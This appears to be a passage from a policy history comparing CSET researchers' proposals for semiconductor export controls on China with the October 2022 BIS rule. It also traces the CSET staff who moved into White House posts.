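The tree begins with equipment. A ban on scanners alone (option 1A) would be the simplest, since the United States would need only two partners and a Chinese fab without scanners would have no use for the rest of the production line. But China might then put billions of dollars into developing scanners while importing everything else. Controlling all the important machines (1C) would force China to replace many technologies at once. Khan also thought that the Dutch and Japanese would cooperate more readily if American firms gave up sales too, though he concedes in an endnote that those firms would lose advanced Chinese customers under a scanner ban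 anyway.

If the Netherlands refused, the United States and Japan could control the other machines on their own (1B). Khan expected this to work less well because China's best prospects for making its own equipment were outside lithography, so the controls might not last as long.

Controls on materials (option 2) would affect fabs sooner, because a fab can use a scanner for years but needs a continual supply of photoresist. When Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea in 2019, it put Samsung's fabs at risk.

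Option 3 would bar American EDA firms from accepting process design kits from advanced Chinese fabs. A process design kit is a set of files that describes a fab's manufacturing process, and EDA firms need it to write software for that process. Under the ban, customers would have no good way to design chips for those fabs. However, export controls cover what leaves the United States, and these kits would be coming in. Khan acknowledged that the government might need another legal power.

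If controls on fabs failed or proved politically impossible, governments would turn to controls on chip design. Khan called options 4A and 4B a backup, to be applied narrowly, because China could pirate EDA software already on customers' computers and the controls could damage American software and design firms. Withholding the leading fabs' design kits from China's small EDA firms (option 5) was safer because almost no sales depended on them.

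If either branch succeeded, China would depend on foreign suppliers, and governments could use that dependence to control who got advanced chips. If China had no advanced fabs, controlling chips from foreign fabs would be enough. If China had the fabs but lacked good designs, governments would also have to stop foreign designs from reaching those fabs (option 7).

Option 6B uses the foreign direct product rule. Khan thought it would work, since TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei when the United States applied the rule in 2020. But it was hard to enforce and an imposition on allies, so Khan wanted to reserve it for serious risks on which cooperation had failed, or to use it as a bargaining tool. Option 6C would extend a separate rule that covers foreign goods containing more than a set share of controlled American content. At the time, the rule did not count the value of a design once a fab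 had turned it into a chip, and Khan proposed including that value.

These recommendations depended on officials refusing licences. Khan's example was SMIC, which the Trump administration had put on the Entity List a month earlier. The listing set a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for 10 nm or below. Nearly all the American equipment for those nodes also works at 14 nm, so it was instead subject to case-by-case review, which usually ended in approval. Khan wanted a presumption of denial whenever the buyer was a Chinese fab, with Congress checking that officials applied it.

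### Where to draw the line

Khan's brief compares four thresholds without settling on one. The table below combines that comparison with the brief's estimates of what equipment makers would lose. The cost column shows the extra cost of the best chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm chips, which were then the most advanced in production.

| Nodes covered | Cost compared with 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment spending affected, 2021 | Suppliers' lost gross margin over two years | Expected effect |
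|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion | Moderate in the near term, since China already had many such fabs |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion | High in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion | High in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | Under 2 times | None | Minimal | Long-lasting, but perhaps too limited to matter |

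The cost penalties come from a model in *AI Chips*, an April 2020 CSET report by Khan and Alexander Mann. The version Khan and Flynn used compares chips with the same number of transistors, and counts the cost of making them and running them for three years, including electricity.

To estimate the suppliers' losses, Khan started with a forecast that fabs in China would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021. American, Japanese and Dutch firms would supply 94 per cent of it and keep about 45 per cent of their revenue as gross margin, or $5.6 billion a year. Khan assumed that sales would take two years to recover, so controls on every fab in China would cost the firms $11.2 billion. Fabs at 28 nm or below accounted for 56.4 per cent of the spending, so controls on those fabs alone would cost $6.3 billion. Khan proposed that governments give the firms research funding equal to their losses,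 partly to persuade allies to join.

The large step in the table is between 28 and 16 nm. Moving the limit to 16 nm would spare about 85 per cent of the equipment sales at stake and still leave China with chips five times as expensive. It would also cover the nodes at which firms made leading AI chips. Khan called 45 nm the "boldest available option" but thought 28 or 16 nm would be more sustainable. This was a clear retreat from the 45 nm limit in the two earlier papers. The 5 nm limit was a fallback in case China learned to make most equipment except EUV machines.

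The cost of a 16 nm limit was low partly because Chinese fabs had barely begun to work at that node, so there were few sales to lose. The cost would have risen as they advanced. The fivefold penalty would be ruinous for a company selling phones but perhaps tolerable for an army that needed a few thousand chips. Khan allowed for this by asking governments to keep their controls on electron-beam and laser lithography, which can make chips in small batches.

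A 16 nm limit would also have been hard to apply to immersion scanners, because the same type of machine serves nodes from 45 down to 7 nm, so officials would have had to consider the fab as well as the machine. For other multi-purpose equipment, Khan suggested granting licences for older fabs and refusing them for advanced ones. Khan thought a Chinese company was unlikely to move machines secretly between fabs, because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's help to install. As a precaution, governments could inspect the fabs or refuse licences to any firm that owned an advanced fab.

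The brief's summary does not discuss these choices and calls for a presumption of denial for advanced equipment, especially EUV and immersion scanners. Without immersion scanners, China could not mass-produce chips at 28 nm, so an official who read only the summary would have understood it to recommend roughly a 28 nm limit.

### Why keep selling the chips

CSET's researchers accepted that export controls on chips encourage the target country to make its own, which is the usual objection to export controls. They thought this objection applied much less to controls on chipmaking machines.

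Flynn's evidence was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When American controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used processors of its own design, and within a year and a half the TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world. Chinese chip designers had gained experience, as well as hundreds of millions of dollars that would have gone to Intel. Flynn added that a Chinese fab may have made the processors on imported equipment, which would support controlling equipment first. The case shows that a chip ban can backfire, but it is a single state project for which cost hardly mattered, and a commercial buyer might not have accepted the substitute.

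Flynn's evidence that equipment was different is weaker. Existing equipment controls had not led China to replace foreign machines on any large scale, which Flynn attributed to the difficulty and expense of making them. But Flynn also noted that governments usually granted licences for machines a generation or two behind the frontier. Chinese fabs could buy most of what they wanted, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would respond to a strict ban.

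Khan also argued in his brief against a general ban on financial grounds. Private Chinese buyers spent far more on American and allied chips than the $15 billion a year that Beijing was putting into its chip industry. Estimates of China's chip market in Khan's endnotes run from under $100 billion to $155 billion a year, depending on whether they include chips re-exported inside other products. On any of these figures, a general ban would have freed much more money for Chinese chipmakers than the state was giving them. It would also have taken revenue from the American firms whose research kept them ahead.

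Equipment makers, by contrast, would lose little in the long run. The world would want the same number of chips wherever firms made them, so fabs that could not open in China would open elsewhere and buy similar machines. Khan and Flynn cited ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said when the Dutch government held back the company's EUV licence that machines it could not sell to one buyer or country would go to another. This reasoning holds only if China can keep buying chips. If a government also banned most chip sales to China, it would remove part of the demand that the new fabs were meant to serve.

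The civilian exception was therefore essential to the plan. Khan wanted governments to deny chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human rights violators and companies working with the military, but to allow exports "for peaceful, commercial uses". The sales at stake were small, since the Pentagon used under 1 per cent of the world's chips and Khan doubted that the Chinese military used much more.

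The exception had the weakness of any control that depends on who the buyer is, as CSET's own *Silicon Twist* showed in June 2022.

### Acting with allies

Khan's other limit was that controls "should not be applied" to an item unless China could not make it and every country able to supply it controlled it together. In the warning example, the United States restricted satellite exports, and foreign firms began serving the customers that American firms could not. Even a permissive American licensing system could do similar harm, because buyers who feared delay or refusal would turn to other suppliers.

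Khan proposed a forum in which seven chip-producing economies would align their export controls, licensing policies and lists of restricted buyers. Its members would be the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. The obvious alternative was the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group of 42 countries, but it works slowly and Russia is a member. Tarun Chhabra, who later worked on the controls at the White House, had made a more general case for alliances while at CSET. In a February 2020 report, he and four co-authors argued that the United States must work with its allies to promote liberal democratic values in AI and prevent authoritarian uses of the technology.

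Allied companies also owned fabs in China. Khan and Flynn called how to treat them a difficult choice and suggested licensing equipment for existing foreign-owned fabs but not for upgrades or new ones. Sparing the existing fabs would weaken the controls considerably. China's share of transistor capacity, including foreign-owned fabs, would fall from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, while the capacity of Chinese-owned firms would nearly disappear. In January 2021 Khan again favoured an exemption, provided that the owners followed the allied rules on selling chips.

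Khan also wanted strict controls on sending controlled technical data to China but light ones on sharing it with foreign engineers in the United States. American law treats showing such data to a foreign employee as an export, called a deemed export, even if the data never leave the country. At most about 6,000 Chinese nationals did skilled technical work in the American chip industry, and strict rules could have driven them back to China with what they knew. Licences for Chinese nationals took almost seven weeks on average in 2019.

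### Monitoring AI chips and cloud computing

In the brief, Khan separately proposed that governments collect information about the chips used to train AI before restricting them. Exporters would report who bought AI chips, which types and how many, perhaps every quarter. The reports would include resale inside China and exports from other countries, which existing American reporting rules did not cover.

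Governments would then apply narrow controls to particular buyers. Khan named two grounds, military use and unsafe or unethical AI development that could start a "race to the bottom" on safety. One example was a foreign government building a large AI system to find security flaws for cyberattacks on the United States. The US government and its allies could withhold the chips while investing in AI for their own defence.

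Khan also suggested defining the chips either by their three-dimensional transistors, which TSMC adopted at 16 nm, or by a performance level that only data-centre chips reach. Phones and other consumer products would be exempt. So would ordinary central processors, because training AI on them is slow and expensive. Khan considered the foreign direct product rule the simplest and most powerful way to put the scheme into effect, and the United States could use it on its own.

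Following chips after the first sale would have been the difficult part, because a Chinese distributor selling to the military would have had no reason to tell a foreign government the truth. Even so, sales records would have shown roughly how many AI chips were entering China and which large companies were buying them. This information would have helped policymakers choose a restriction.

Cloud computing (option 8) offered a way around any chip control, since a customer can rent time on a chip without importing it. A Chinese organisation could set up a shell company in the United States and buy computing power anonymously. Khan proposed that cloud companies should check who the customer was and what the computing was for when a purchase exceeded some large size. If exporting the same chips to that customer would need a licence, renting them could need one too. Export controls did not cover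 such services, and Khan left open which law could.

### What Congress heard

CSET's researchers took a simpler version of the plan to Congress. In September 2020, Matheny testified to the House Budget Committee that the United States should work with its allies on joint research and on "enforcing multilateral export controls" on the equipment for advanced chips. Matheny cited Khan and Flynn's paper and told the committee that the United States and its allies made over 90 per cent of this equipment. The testimony, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce* (Matheny 2020), recommended controls in only one sentence and was mostly about immigration, research funding and the benefits of AI.

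Six months later, in *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*, Khan (2021) similarly advised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the US should tighten multilateral controls on equipment, do joint research with allies and pay for new American fabs. Khan also called for tight controls on technology going to human rights abusers, and for cooperation with competitors, "including China", to avoid races to the bottom in AI.

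When Senator Mitt Romney asked at a Senate hearing how the United States could develop a strategy to match China's, Khan replied that China still depended on the United States and its allies for semiconductors and was investing heavily to escape that dependence (U.S. Senate, 2021). He said that preserving this leverage would have "huge geopolitical and strategic relevance". Khan told Senator Mike Rounds that export controls should be more multilateral and more targeted.

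The most detailed request came in July 2021, in *Microelectronics* (Hunt 2021), testimony to a subcommittee of the House intelligence committee. Hunt repeated the January brief's main recommendation almost word for word, including the presumption of denial and the two kinds of scanner. Hunt also asked that US intelligence agencies prioritize mapping the chip supply chain and monitoring China's progress in chipmaking equipment, so that the controls would stay up to date.

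The three written statements gave Congress CSET's case for equipment controls more than a year before the October 2022 rule. None mentioned the exception for civilian chip sales or the proposal to monitor AI chips. A member of Congress who relied on them would have known which machines CSET wanted to withhold, but not that the plan depended on continuing to sell China most of its chips.

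## The October 2022 rule compared with CSET's proposals

In a January 2021 brief, the fullest version of CSET's plan, Khan recommended that the United States and its allies jointly withhold chipmaking equipment from China but continue to sell it most chips. The October 2022 rule restricted the equipment, but it also cut off sales of the best AI chips to every buyer in China, and the United States imposed it alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published the rule in the Federal Register on 13 October. The main equipment limits had taken effect on 7 October, and the chip limits followed on 21 October.

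### The limits on chips and supercomputers

The new control covers a chip only if it meets two thresholds. The chip must be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, counting both directions and excluding its links to working memory. It must also score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power, which BIS calculates by multiplying the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The data-transfer threshold limits the control to chips that can work in large groups, as AI training requires.

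Longer numbers are more precise but take more computation. A typical AI chip does half as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives the same result for both. This lets BIS compare chips that use different formats. If the results for a chip differ, BIS uses the highest. BIS takes the speeds from the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

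Nvidia's A100, which had needed a licence for export to China since August 2022, illustrates the calculation. For most number formats, Nvidia's data sheet gives two speeds, one twice the other. The higher speed relies on sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. The lower speed is for ordinary, or dense, calculation, according to slides from Nvidia (2021), and the rule counts only dense speeds.

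| Number format | Bits | Trillions of operations a second | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit integer | 4 | 1,248 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer | 8 | 624 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating point | 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| 64-bit floating point | 64 | 19.5 | 1,248 |

The A100's highest product is 4,992, 4 per cent over the limit. Its links to other A100s carry 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit, and its ordinary connection to the rest of the server adds another 64, so the chip exceeds that limit too.

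The limit is so close to the A100's total that officials probably started from that chip and rounded down. This left an obvious way around the control. Nvidia could have cut the A100's links to 500 gigabytes a second, for a total of 564, and sold the chip to most Chinese customers with its computing power intact. Nvidia's older V100, with links of 300 gigabytes a second, was also below the limit.

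BIS used a separate control to cover large machines built from less powerful chips. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, enough space for about 400 server racks. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. By Nvidia's published speeds, about 5,100 A100s or 12,700 V100s would reach the threshold. An exporter that knows its chips are going into such a machine in China needs a licence even for V100s, and BIS applies a presumption of denial. The control depends on what the exporter knows, so a buyer who hid the purpose of an order could still get the chips.

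### The limits on chip factories

For manufacturing, most of the limits depend on which fab will use the product. A company needs a licence to send any item under American jurisdiction to a fab in China if it knows that the fab makes advanced chips. The rule defines these separately for each kind of chip:

| Kind of chip | Limit | What the limit measures |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14 nm or less, or non-planar transistors | The node, or transistors that stand up from the silicon surface |
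| DRAM | 18 nm half-pitch or less | Half the distance between repeated features in the memory |
| NAND flash | 128 layers or more | The number of layers of memory cells in the stack |

"Any item" includes spare parts, chemicals and software as well as machines. An exporter that cannot find out what a Chinese fab makes also needs a licence, but only for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technical data.

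BIS also listed eleven kinds of machine that need an export licence for any buyer in China, however old the buyer's technology. All of them deposit thin films of metal or other material, mostly for the tiny contacts and wires inside a chip. The definitions are very specific. One, for example, covers machines that can fill a hole with cobalt or tungsten and leave no gap wider than 3 nm. The list contains no scanners, etching machines or inspection machines.

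The rule also protects the lead in chipmaking equipment. Exporters need a licence for any item, including parts and components, that they know a company in China will use to develop or produce such equipment. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, said the purpose was to prevent China from replicating the machines it could no longer buy. He was speaking on 27 October at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

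### Americans abroad and foreign-made goods

These limits apply only to goods under American jurisdiction, which would have left Chinese fabs free to buy many foreign machines and hire Americans to run them. To restrict the Americans, BIS used its power to regulate support for foreign weapons programmes by "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and companies. Under the rule, they need a licence to ship, help to ship or service even a wholly foreign product for an advanced Chinese fab. For example, an American engineer would need a licence to repair a Japanese machine in a 14 nm fab in Shanghai.

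Estevez admitted that this provision had "surprised a lot of people". He told the CNAS audience that he wanted to reach the people who made decisions and worked on the production lines, not "the billing clerk". CSIS reported that ASML had told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. At least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip firms were American citizens who might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship.

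For foreign-made goods, BIS wrote three new versions of the foreign direct product rule:

- The advanced computing version covers chips above the two performance limits, and computers containing them, that are going to China.
- The supercomputer version covers a wider range of foreign goods that will go into a Chinese supercomputer or help to build one.
- The Entity List version covers foreign goods for 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the list, including seven national supercomputing centres, the surveillance companies SenseTime and Dahua, and several universities.

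Every advanced fab uses American machines, so in practice TSMC could no longer make a chip above the limits for a Chinese designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a Chinese company that has used American software to design such a chip to get an American licence before sending its production files out of China.

### The rule and the papers, item by item

The table compares the rule with Khan's brief. The row on parts for Chinese toolmakers also draws on the March 2021 study by Hunt, Khan and Peterson.

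| Item | CSET's proposals | October 2022 rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Scanners first, ideally with all other chokepoint machines | Any item for advanced fabs, and eleven deposition machines for any buyer; no scanners on the new list | Partial match |
| Node threshold | Four options from 45 to 5 nm, with 28 or 16 nm the more sustainable | 16/14 nm or non-planar transistors for logic; separate limits for memory | Close match for logic |
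| Presumption of denial | Whenever the buyer is a Chinese fab | For Chinese-owned advanced fabs, and for the eleven listed machines | Close match |
| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Possible exemption for existing fabs whose owners obey the chip controls | Case-by-case review | Close match |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Control important components | Licence for any item | Rule goes further |
| Chips | Deny them to military, state and abusive users; sell freely to civilians | Presumption of denial for every buyer in China above the performance limits | Opposite for AI chips |
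| Foreign direct product rule | Keep for serious risks, or use as a bargaining tool | Three new versions | Same tool, broader use |
| US persons | No such option | Licence for Americans who support advanced fabs | New in the rule |
| Foreign engineers in the US | Exempt them from new controls on technical data | Exempt from the new list-based controls | Close match |
| Cloud access | Check large purchases and perhaps require licences | No provision | Missing from the rule |
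| EDA software | Stop support for advanced Chinese fabs; restrict chip designers only as a backup | Covers software for advanced fabs and software specially designed for controlled chips | Partial match |
| Allied participation | All supplying countries together, or no control | United States alone | Opposite |

### Where the rule and the papers agree

The rule most clearly matches CSET's proposals on advanced Chinese-owned fabs. Khan had found that SMIC's Entity List entry left nearly all advanced American equipment to case-by-case review, which usually led to approval. The rule closed this loophole by moving the threshold to 16/14 nm, covering any item whether or not older fabs could also use it, and setting a presumption of denial.

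The match between the rule and CSET's proposals is quite specific, but the officials who handled SMIC's licence applications would have met the same problem. Estevez disputed that approval was routine, putting the approval rate for China at about 67 per cent, not the 95 per cent he kept hearing. He also said that companies do not apply when they know the answer will be no. BIS's forecasts are consistent with this. It expected the rule to bring in about 1,700 more applications a year, but only about 75 for the newly listed machines and for other supplies to Chinese fabs and toolmakers.

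The 16 nm threshold looks like stronger evidence of borrowing, because both texts pair the node with the type of transistor. Khan's list of chokepoints includes chips made with "non-planar processes", which he says are typically 16 nm or below. The rule treats a logic fab as advanced if its chips have non-planar transistors or are made at 16 nm or below.

However, there is an engineering reason to pair the node number with the transistor type. As Khan notes, all the leading chipmakers had adopted non-planar transistors by the 14 nm node, but they gave similar processes different names, and Intel's 22 nm process was about equal to its rivals' 16 and 14 nm ones. A rule that used only the number would have treated equivalent fabs differently, so anyone drafting one with an engineer's help would probably have added the transistor type. The threshold also matches the level China's best fabs had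 reached in January 2021, when SMIC had a little 14 nm production. A government that wanted to stop China's progress without affecting most of its existing industry had few other thresholds to choose from.

Khan's brief also offered four thresholds, 45, 28, 16 and 5 nm, so a reader looking for CSET's influence could have found a match in its table whichever one BIS chose. BIS chose 16 nm, which fits the brief's economic case because that limit spared most equipment sales, but Khan did not settle on it.

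The rule's memory limits seem to come from somewhere other than the brief, which has no threshold for layers of NAND and no separate one for DRAM. Khan's list of advanced fabs in China gives 17 nm as the best node of CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, and 18 nm for the South Korean firm SK Hynix. A 16 nm limit on all chips would have missed both, while the rule's 18 nm limit for DRAM covers them.

Apart from lithography, Khan's best candidates were tools for etching one layer of atoms at a time, advanced ion implanters, and machines for measuring and inspecting wafers. None of these is among the eleven machines on BIS's list. American machines of those types still need a licence if they are going to an advanced fab, so the rule does much of what Khan wanted through a different control. But BIS reserved the strictest treatment for deposition machines, which it defined by temperatures, pressures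 and chemical compounds that do not appear in Khan's brief.

The rule's most important omission is immersion scanners, which CSET had put first. The United States does not make them, and none of the three new foreign direct product rules covered scanner sales to Chinese fabs in general. The limits on US persons could still keep American staff from helping with them.

For the foreign-owned fabs that Khan had suggested exempting, BIS promised to consider the level of technology, the customers and the owner's compliance plans. The exception covers firms headquartered in the United States or in a group of friendly countries and territories that includes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CSIS reported that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix soon obtained one-year licences. The match with Khan's suggestion is weak evidence of CSET's influence, because TSMC was making 16 nm chips in China and SK Hynix 18 nm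 memory, and without an exception the rule would have hit companies whose governments' support Washington needed.

The treatment of foreign engineers is a less obvious match. Khan wanted new controls to exempt deemed exports, which involve sharing technical data with foreign employees in the United States. The rule exempts them for the technology behind the chips and machines it newly lists. Few people outside the field would have thought of this exemption, but American employers would have, because without it they would lose staff or have to wait for licences.

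The October 2022 rule requires a licence for software "specially designed" to develop or produce chips above the performance limits, and its limits on fabs also cover software that an advanced fab will use. A general-purpose EDA program for a Chinese company designing phone chips does not clearly fall under either provision. This is close to Khan's order of preference, in which controls on Chinese chip designers were only a backup. CSIS's summary overstates the rule's reach when it describes the controls as blocking China's access to American software for designing high-end chips.

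### Sales to civilian buyers

The rule differs most from CSET's advice in who may buy AI chips. Under Khan's plan, a Chinese hospital or online shop could have kept buying A100s, while a weapons laboratory could not. BIS set a presumption of denial for all three. This policy covered even an American company's data centre in Shanghai, because the exception for foreign-owned firms applied only to items for making chips. BIS did allow repairs and software updates for chips that customers in China already owned. Until April 2023, it also let foreign companies keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere.

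For the chip trade as a whole, the rule differed less from CSET's proposals. Khan feared that broad controls would cost American firms much of their Chinese revenue, and the rule left most of that trade alone. Estevez stressed that he had "no problem" with China making chips for car airbags, but access to those chips doesn't help Chinese AI companies. For AI, the subject of CSET's work, the rule reversed CSET's recommendation.

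Part of Khan's brief resembles the chip control. His monitoring scheme for AI chips could also have used a performance threshold to identify data-centre chips. However, sales of chips above the threshold would only have had to be reported, and only sales to particular buyers would have been refused. The brief gives no figure for the threshold and does not mention the speed of the links between chips. BIS's two thresholds match the A100's data sheet much more closely than they match anything in the brief.

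*Silicon Twist*, a later CSET paper, judged that rules aimed at particular buyers were unlikely to be enough, which gave officials a reason to depart from CSET's earlier advice, including Khan's civilian exception. BIS made a similar argument based on military-civil fusion. The paper may have influenced officials, but confirming that would require evidence of what they read and discussed, which the text of the rule does not provide.

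The order of the controls also departs from the intent of CSET's advice. Flynn had wanted equipment controls in force before any broad controls on chips, and BIS's equipment limits did take effect two weeks before its chip limits. But the equipment limits did not yet cover Dutch or Japanese machines, so Chinese fabs could still turn to suppliers in those countries.

### Acting without allies

Khan wanted countries to control an item only if every country that could supply it did so. BIS described its new controls as "unilateral" and promised to replace them if an international export control group adopted its own controls. According to CSIS, talks with allies earlier in 2022 had been inconclusive. When they announced the rule, officials conceded that the controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join.

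Estevez defended the United States' decision to act before its allies. He said that it had to act when it did for national security reasons, and that its allies knew what was coming. He also argued that only American firms made the eleven listed machines, so no foreign company could immediately replace them. ASML or Tokyo Electron might eventually develop equivalents, but he expected an agreement with allies before then. He would not give a date for the agreement, and called the American action a "down payment".

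His second argument comes close to meeting Khan's condition. The United States can meet it alone if it is the only supplier of a machine. Estevez also accepted the general principle, saying that stopping an American firm from shipping something available everywhere would achieve nothing.

The argument does not apply to the rest of the rule. The limits on advanced fabs cover any American item, including types of machine that Japanese and Dutch firms also sell. Khan had warned against this kind of control, and American toolmakers stood to lose sales to foreign rivals. Estevez acknowledged that officials wanted the controls to be multilateral. CSIS reported that companies complained that the rule sometimes covered technology available from other suppliers, and that foreign customers might stop using American products in their designs.

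On chips, acting alone departed less from CSET's proposals, because Khan had accepted that the United States could use the foreign direct product rule without partners. He still preferred cooperation, partly because heavy use of the rule might lead foreign firms to develop machines with no American content.

CSIS set out a further argument for speed, which was that a long negotiation would have given China time to divide the allies and that the United States had more leverage in 2022 than it could expect to have later. If that is right, Khan's condition could have given the slowest ally an effective veto. The harm from ignoring the condition depended on whether the Dutch and Japanese joined soon, which nobody could know in October 2022.

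Khan wrote that the United States would invite Dutch and Japanese cooperation by putting more "skin in the game", meaning it would restrict its own machines as well as asking them to restrict theirs. Estevez used the same phrase when the moderator at CNAS asked how he would bring in the two countries. He replied that the United States kept hearing that it should have "skin in the game" and had now shown that it did.

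The shared phrase is poor evidence that Estevez or his staff took the idea from Khan. It is a stock expression in business and politics, and Estevez used it in an unscripted answer. He was responding to a question about allies and presented the phrase as something others kept telling the United States, so he may well have picked it up from allies. The reasoning is not distinctive either, since any American asking the Dutch to give up sales would expect them to ask what American companies were giving up. The two men also meant different things by the phrase, as Khan's American controls were part of a joint package, whereas Estevez was defending controls that the United States had imposed before its allies agreed.

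### What the similarities can show

Khan's brief was public 21 months before the rule, so officials could have used it, but the text offers little evidence that they did. The brief lists thirteen options and four thresholds, and a list that long is likely to overlap with whatever a government later chooses. The two texts share no unusual number or mistake that would suggest copying. The pairing of 16 nm with non-planar transistors and the exemption for foreign engineers come closest, but both have ordinary explanations.

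Some of the resemblance may also exist because CSET drew on earlier government measures. Khan took the foreign direct product rule from BIS's 2020 action against Huawei, and developed his argument for a presumption of denial partly by criticising BIS's listing of SMIC. When BIS used the same tools in 2022, it may have drawn on its own experience, on CSET's account of that experience, or on both.

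The rule's departures from CSET's proposals don't prove that CSET lacked influence. An official might have relied on CSET's map of the supply chain to see where China was weak, but rejected its advice on civilian sales and allies. Readers also can't tell from the rule's text whether any official who used CSET's ideas got them from reading the papers or from having worked on them.

The comparison counts against the strongest claim about CSET, which is Davis's statement in Jacobin that the controls "gave every indication" of the centre's careful direction. If CSET had carefully directed the rule, it would be very unlikely to have dropped the two conditions on which the centre's plan depended, and it would probably have addressed immersion scanners.

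## CSET researchers who entered government

Four CSET researchers joined the White House staff in 2021: Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan. Chhabra and Buchanan were still there when the rule came out on 7 October 2022, and Khan probably was too. Matheny, the most senior of the four, had left in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote the rule, appears to have had nobody from CSET on its staff at the time. Three CSET researchers went to the Commerce Department, but one joined BIS about a year after the rule and the other two worked outside the bureau.

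| Person | Role at CSET | Government post | Dates | In that post on 7 October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | NSC senior director for technology and national security, later coordinator | January 2021 to 2025 | Yes, as senior director |
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | NSC coordinator for technology and national security, with two other White House titles | March 2021 to June 2022 | No |
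| Ben Buchanan | Senior fellow and head of the CyberAI project | NSC director for technology and national security | Joined the White House in 2021; in this post until 2023 | Yes |
| | | White House special adviser for AI | June 2023 to January 2025 | No |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow | NSC director for technology and national security | From 2021 | Probably |
| | | Adviser to the secretary of commerce | By December 2023 | Probably not |
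| Will Hunt | Research analyst | Adviser in the Commerce Department's CHIPS Office | After August 2022 | Uncertain, but the office handled subsidies |
| Emily Weinstein | Research fellow | Adviser at BIS | After August 2023 | No |

### Four moves to the White House

Chhabra was the first of these researchers to move from CSET into government. The Biden-Harris Transition named him an NSC senior director on 8 January 2021 (*President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members*, 2021). He was the only one of the 21 listed appointees who came from CSET. Others came from Brookings and the Center for a New American Security, and at least 13 had served in the Obama administration.

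Tarun Chhabra had also worked in government before joining CSET. According to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*, he wrote speeches for the secretary of defense from 2013 to 2015 and worked on the National Security Council staff until 2017. He then spent two years at Brookings and two at CSET. This was a fairly ordinary path for a Democratic official, who could expect to work at think tanks during a Republican presidency.

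CSET made Matheny's appointment public on Twitter on 8 March 2021, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists the titles he held concurrently. He was NSC coordinator for technology and national security and a deputy assistant to the president. He also ran the national security work of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, as one of its deputy directors. He stayed for about 15 months. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, so Matheny was in office for that decision but not for the last few months of work on the rule.

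Matheny hired Buchanan, who had run CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan became White House special adviser for AI in June 2023, according to Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025). The host who introduced him in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) said that he had been an NSC director before that, so in October 2022 he was one of several directors working on technology. Some later biographies wrongly give him the more senior title for this period. For example, Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* (2026) lists him as special adviser from 2021 to 2025.

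Khan was the last, or nearly the last, of the four to enter government. He testified to the Senate as a CSET researcher in March 2021 and joined the NSC as a director later that year. For part of his time at the NSC, he was also a visiting professor at ARLIS, a University of Maryland security laboratory, according to his biography there.

### What each post could do

NSC staff call the meetings, choose which questions the departments discuss, and draft the options for the national security adviser and the president. This gives them considerable power, because a president rarely chooses an option that nobody has drafted. But they cannot issue regulations or refuse licences, and a department can easily block their proposals by taking its objection to a more senior meeting.

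On the staff, a director handles a few subjects, a senior director runs an office of directors, and a coordinator ranks above the senior director. Judging by their titles, Khan and Buchanan worked in Chhabra's office, and Matheny oversaw it until June 2022. Former CSET staff therefore held posts at all three levels of the White House group that dealt with chips. This is the best evidence in the career records that CSET mattered. When the departments met to discuss equipment controls, the chair had likely spent two years among the researchers who proposed those controls.

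Chip controls were only part of that office's work. At a public event a week before the rule came out, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Global China* (2022), Chhabra discussed chip subsidies, biotechnology, foreign investment, the immigration of engineers, and technology partnerships with India, Israel, South Korea and the European Union. Protecting American technology was one of four parts of the strategy he described. Because its work was so broad, the office would have depended on its directors for technical knowledge of chips, and Khan knew more about chip technology than almost anyone in Washington.

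Matheny's OSTP title added less. The science office advises the president on research and technology, but it has no authority over export licences.

BIS staff turn a policy into law by defining the controlled items, setting the thresholds and writing the exceptions. They then decide on licence applications together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Much of the October 2022 rule's practical effect depended on this work. For example, a few White House staff could hardly have defined the eleven deposition machines without engineers from the departments.

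The officials in charge at BIS had not come from CSET. Alan Estevez, the under secretary, had spent 36 years at the Defense Department before Biden nominated him, a move reported in the South China Morning Post's *Biden taps ex-Pentagon official for China tech position*. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration under him, later told The Wire China that deciding what to control was "a fraught process" and that the information her staff relied on kept changing.

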